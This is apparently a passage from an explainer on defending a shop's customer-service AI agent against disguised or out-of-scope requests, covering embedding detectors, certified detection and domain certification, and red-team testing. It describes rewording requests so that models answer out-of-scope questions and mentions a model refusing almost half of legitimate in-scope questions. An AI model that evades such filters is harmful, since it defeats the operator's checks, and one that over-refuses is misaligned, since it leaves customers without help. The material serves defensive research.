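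The best evidence in the T3 paper is a test of its detector, which is based on text embeddings, with 46 harmful requests that other researchers had disguised as harmless questions. T3 separated these from normal prompts with an AUROC of 0.98. The paper gives a false alarm rate of 4.35%, but this is probably a miss rate, because it equals 2 of the 46 disguised requests and doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 250 normal prompts. The test has two weaknesses. The disguised requests came from an earlier paper, so nobody had designed them to get past T3. All the normal prompts came from a single collection, so T3 may have separated the prompts partly by source.

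T3 did much worse on BeaverTails and XSTest, where the harmful prompts also looked like ordinary questions. Ganguly and colleagues also tried to separate preferred from rejected replies in a dataset where the two often differed by only a few words, and no method did much better than chance. They conclude that detectors of this kind fail when safe and harmful texts overlap.

Lei and colleagues found signs of such overlap when they tested system prompts with the reworded questions. In a plot of mathematics questions and in-scope questions for a medical scheduling agent, rewording moved the centre of the mathematics questions closer to the in-scope ones, although a model judged that 98.6% of all the reworded questions were still requests for the same thing. The plot alone is weak evidence, because it reduces many dimensions to two with a method that distorts distances, and the paper reports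 no distances in the original space. But most models also refused far fewer of the reworded questions, which suggests that rewording made them harder to recognise as out of scope.

These questions were not adapted to the models being tested. When Lei and colleagues reworded a request further, they got flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic to answer a coding question outside the agent's scope. They withheld the details for safety reasons.

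The two findings are compatible, because hostile inputs work in different ways. The premise is most plausible for inputs that depend on a strange form, such as a meaningless string of characters that a program found to disrupt a particular model. It is much less plausible when ordinary words are enough. An out-of-scope request doesn't need to exploit an obscure weakness, because the model can usually write the essay and may be willing to.

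The premise fails completely for false statements in normal language. "My kettle has not arrived" is the same sentence whether or not the kettle has arrived, so no detector that reads only the message can distinguish an honest claim from a dishonest one. Likewise, a tracking page with a false status can look exactly like one with a true status.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, for some models, no filter that is much faster than the model can reliably tell certain hostile prompts from normal ones, even though the two may differ statistically. The proof assumes that nobody can solve a certain kind of cryptographic puzzle quickly. The theorem concerns specially constructed models, so it doesn't show that the shop's filter will fail, but it does rule out a general proof that a fast filter is enough for every model.

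### Guarantees for images

A certified detector comes with a proof that its score stays within a limit for every small change to an input, including untested ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues calculate this limit using ranges instead of single values. Suppose one unit in a network computes 2a − b from two pixels with brightness a = 0.50 and b = 0.20, and each brightness may change by up to 0.01. The unit's value must then lie between 2 × 0.49 − 0.21 = 0.77 and 2 × 0.51 − 0.19 = 0.83. Repeating the calculation through every layer gives an upper limit on the network's confidence.

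The researchers trained networks to keep this limit low on unfamiliar images. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, they proved that no permitted change could raise the confidence above 22.7%. With ten classes, complete uncertainty would be 10%. The table gives AUROCs for detecting photographs of new kinds of object. The true worst-case AUROC lies between the last two columns, because an attack may miss the most harmful change and a proof may underestimate the AUROC.

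| Training method | Unchanged photographs | After attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0 |
| With other images | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0 |
| With attacked images | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0 |
| With guarantees for 80% of other images | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| With guarantees for all other images | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

A guaranteed AUROC of 0 means that the method proves nothing about the network, not that the network always fails. On this near OOD test, even the best guarantee was barely above chance, and achieving it made detection of unchanged photographs much worse. The guaranteed AUROC was far higher, at 0.98, when the normal images were house numbers and the unfamiliar ones were photographs of objects.

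Training with attacked images gave the best result after an attack, but such results can be misleading. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that they would have significantly overestimated some detectors if they had used only one kind of attack. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) broke two published defences with better-adapted attacks in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) later made guarantees easier to obtain with a method that works with any network architecture and needs no extra training, described in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*.

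### Why small changes are hard to define for text

Words can't be changed by a small percentage the way a pixel's brightness can. Changed words can be counted, but the count is a poor measure of how much the meaning changed. "Refund the toaster I bought here" and "Refund the toaster I bought there" differ by one word, and only the first is in scope. A filter that guaranteed the same label after any one-word change would mislabel one of them. A customer can also replace every word in a message without changing the request.

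Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, count the words that someone inserts, deletes or replaces. Their classifier makes many copies of a text, deletes random words from each and takes a majority vote on the label. A few changed words have limited influence because most copies no longer contain them. Let p be the share of copies that vote for the winning label and d the probability of deleting each word. If someone replaces r words, the share is still at least about

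p − (1 − dʳ).

With p = 0.9 and d = 0.9, the share after four replacements is at least 0.56, so the label can't change if there are only two possible labels. After five replacements, the lower limit is 0.49, which is below half, so the label is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

The tests used classifiers for reviews, spam and unreliable news, on texts averaging 134 to 270 words. On average, the guarantee covered about one to twelve changed words, depending on the dataset and the version of the method. Accuracy on unchanged texts fell from 69% to about 57% on one dataset and by less than six percentage points on the others. *CluCERT* (2025) also takes a vote over altered copies, but makes them by replacing words with others of similar meaning.

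Neither method would help the shop much. A customer can easily change more than twelve words, and many messages aren't that long. If the filter deleted each word of "Where is order 4417?" with 90% probability, about two thirds of the copies would be empty. Huang and colleagues adjust the deletion rate to the length of the text, but a short message still gives the filter few words to vote on.

### Certifying the reply

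A guarantee can cover every possible request if it limits the agent's replies instead. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, pair a capable language model with a small guide model trained only on text from the permitted domain. The capable model writes a reply y to a request x. If the reply has N tokens, the system accepts it only when

log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)) ≤ kN,

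where L and G are the probabilities that the capable model and the guide give the reply, and k sets how strict the check is. The system tries up to T times and then declines. For any request, the probability that it gives a particular reply is therefore at most

2^(kN) · T · G(y).

The limit holds however the request is worded because the request is not part of the guide's input. Suppose k = 3, T = 1 and the reply has 20 tokens. If the guide gives each token of an off-topic reply a probability of 0.01, the limit is (8 × 0.01)²⁰, or about 10⁻²². If it gives each token of an order update a probability of 0.1, the limit is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, which is high enough to allow a normal reply.

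Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare, computing news and medical answers. With k set to reject 10% of in-domain texts, the limit was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the out-of-domain texts. Even over a million requests, the chance of producing any one of those texts would be at most one in 10,000. Stricter limits also block more useful answers, and the medical system's benchmark score fell from 73.4% to 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵, and to 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰.

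The limit applies to each reply separately, and there are so many possible off-topic replies that the researchers could not usefully limit the total probability of giving one. Short replies are also a problem because whether they are acceptable can depend on the question. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax reports but not to one about showers. The method could help the shop block essays and code, but it can't stop the agent from promising a refund for a toaster bought elsewhere, because "Your refund is on its way" is a normal reply for a shop.

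### What the shop can do

The shop should have its detectors tested by people who know how they work, since a real attacker may learn this too. For example, testers could be given 100 goals, such as obtaining an essay or a refund for another shop's goods, and up to 20 tries at each in the sandbox.

| Tries allowed per goal | Goals reached |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 100 |
| 5 | 19 of 100 |
| 20 | 41 of 100 |

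Reporting only the 6% would be misleading. Extrapolating from it would also be wrong, because 20 independent tries with a 6% chance each would reach 71 goals on average. The shop therefore has to measure success at each number of tries it cares about and report both. Bitterwolf and colleagues likewise state how many steps and restarts their attacks used.

Testing in the sandbox doesn't affect customers, but the changes the shop makes afterward may. If the shop lowers its threshold to catch more disguised requests, it will also flag more honest ones. Stricter instructions can also cause the agent to refuse honest requests, like the policy reminder that led Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to refuse almost half of its in-scope questions.

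For refunds, checking the proposed action usually protects better than reading the request more suspiciously. Before issuing a refund, the shop's software can confirm that the order exists, belongs to this customer and qualifies for that amount. This stops the toaster refund however the customer words the request, because the wording can't change those records. The evidence must come from a source the customer can't edit, so a customer's own note on an order doesn't count. The check also delays honest customers whose records are wrong, such as someone whose missing parcel was mistakenly marked as delivered. A human should be able to overrule the check in those cases.

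The shop should also keep scores and thresholds private. If a refusal came with a novelty score, someone could see whether each new wording was closer to being accepted. Emde and colleagues note that an attacker on their system learns only whether it accepted a reply. Secrecy slows the search for a wording that gets through but doesn't prevent it. It also makes refusals less helpful, because a customer with an honest question can't see what caused the refusal. The agent can still explain what it handles and offer help from a person.

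Limiting repeated tries reduces how many goals an attacker can reach. In the example test, a limit of five tries instead of 20 would cut the goals reached from 41 to 19. Limits also matter within a conversation, because Lei and colleagues found that models refused fewer disguised questions after answering one.

A limit mainly hurts customers whose messages the filter already misclassifies. Someone who writes in slang about a late birthday parcel may reword the message several times and trigger an alarm each time. So after a few alarms, the shop should pass the conversation to a person and keep the order lookup available instead of blocking the account. It should count refund attempts by order as well as by account, because a new account is often free but a new order costs money.
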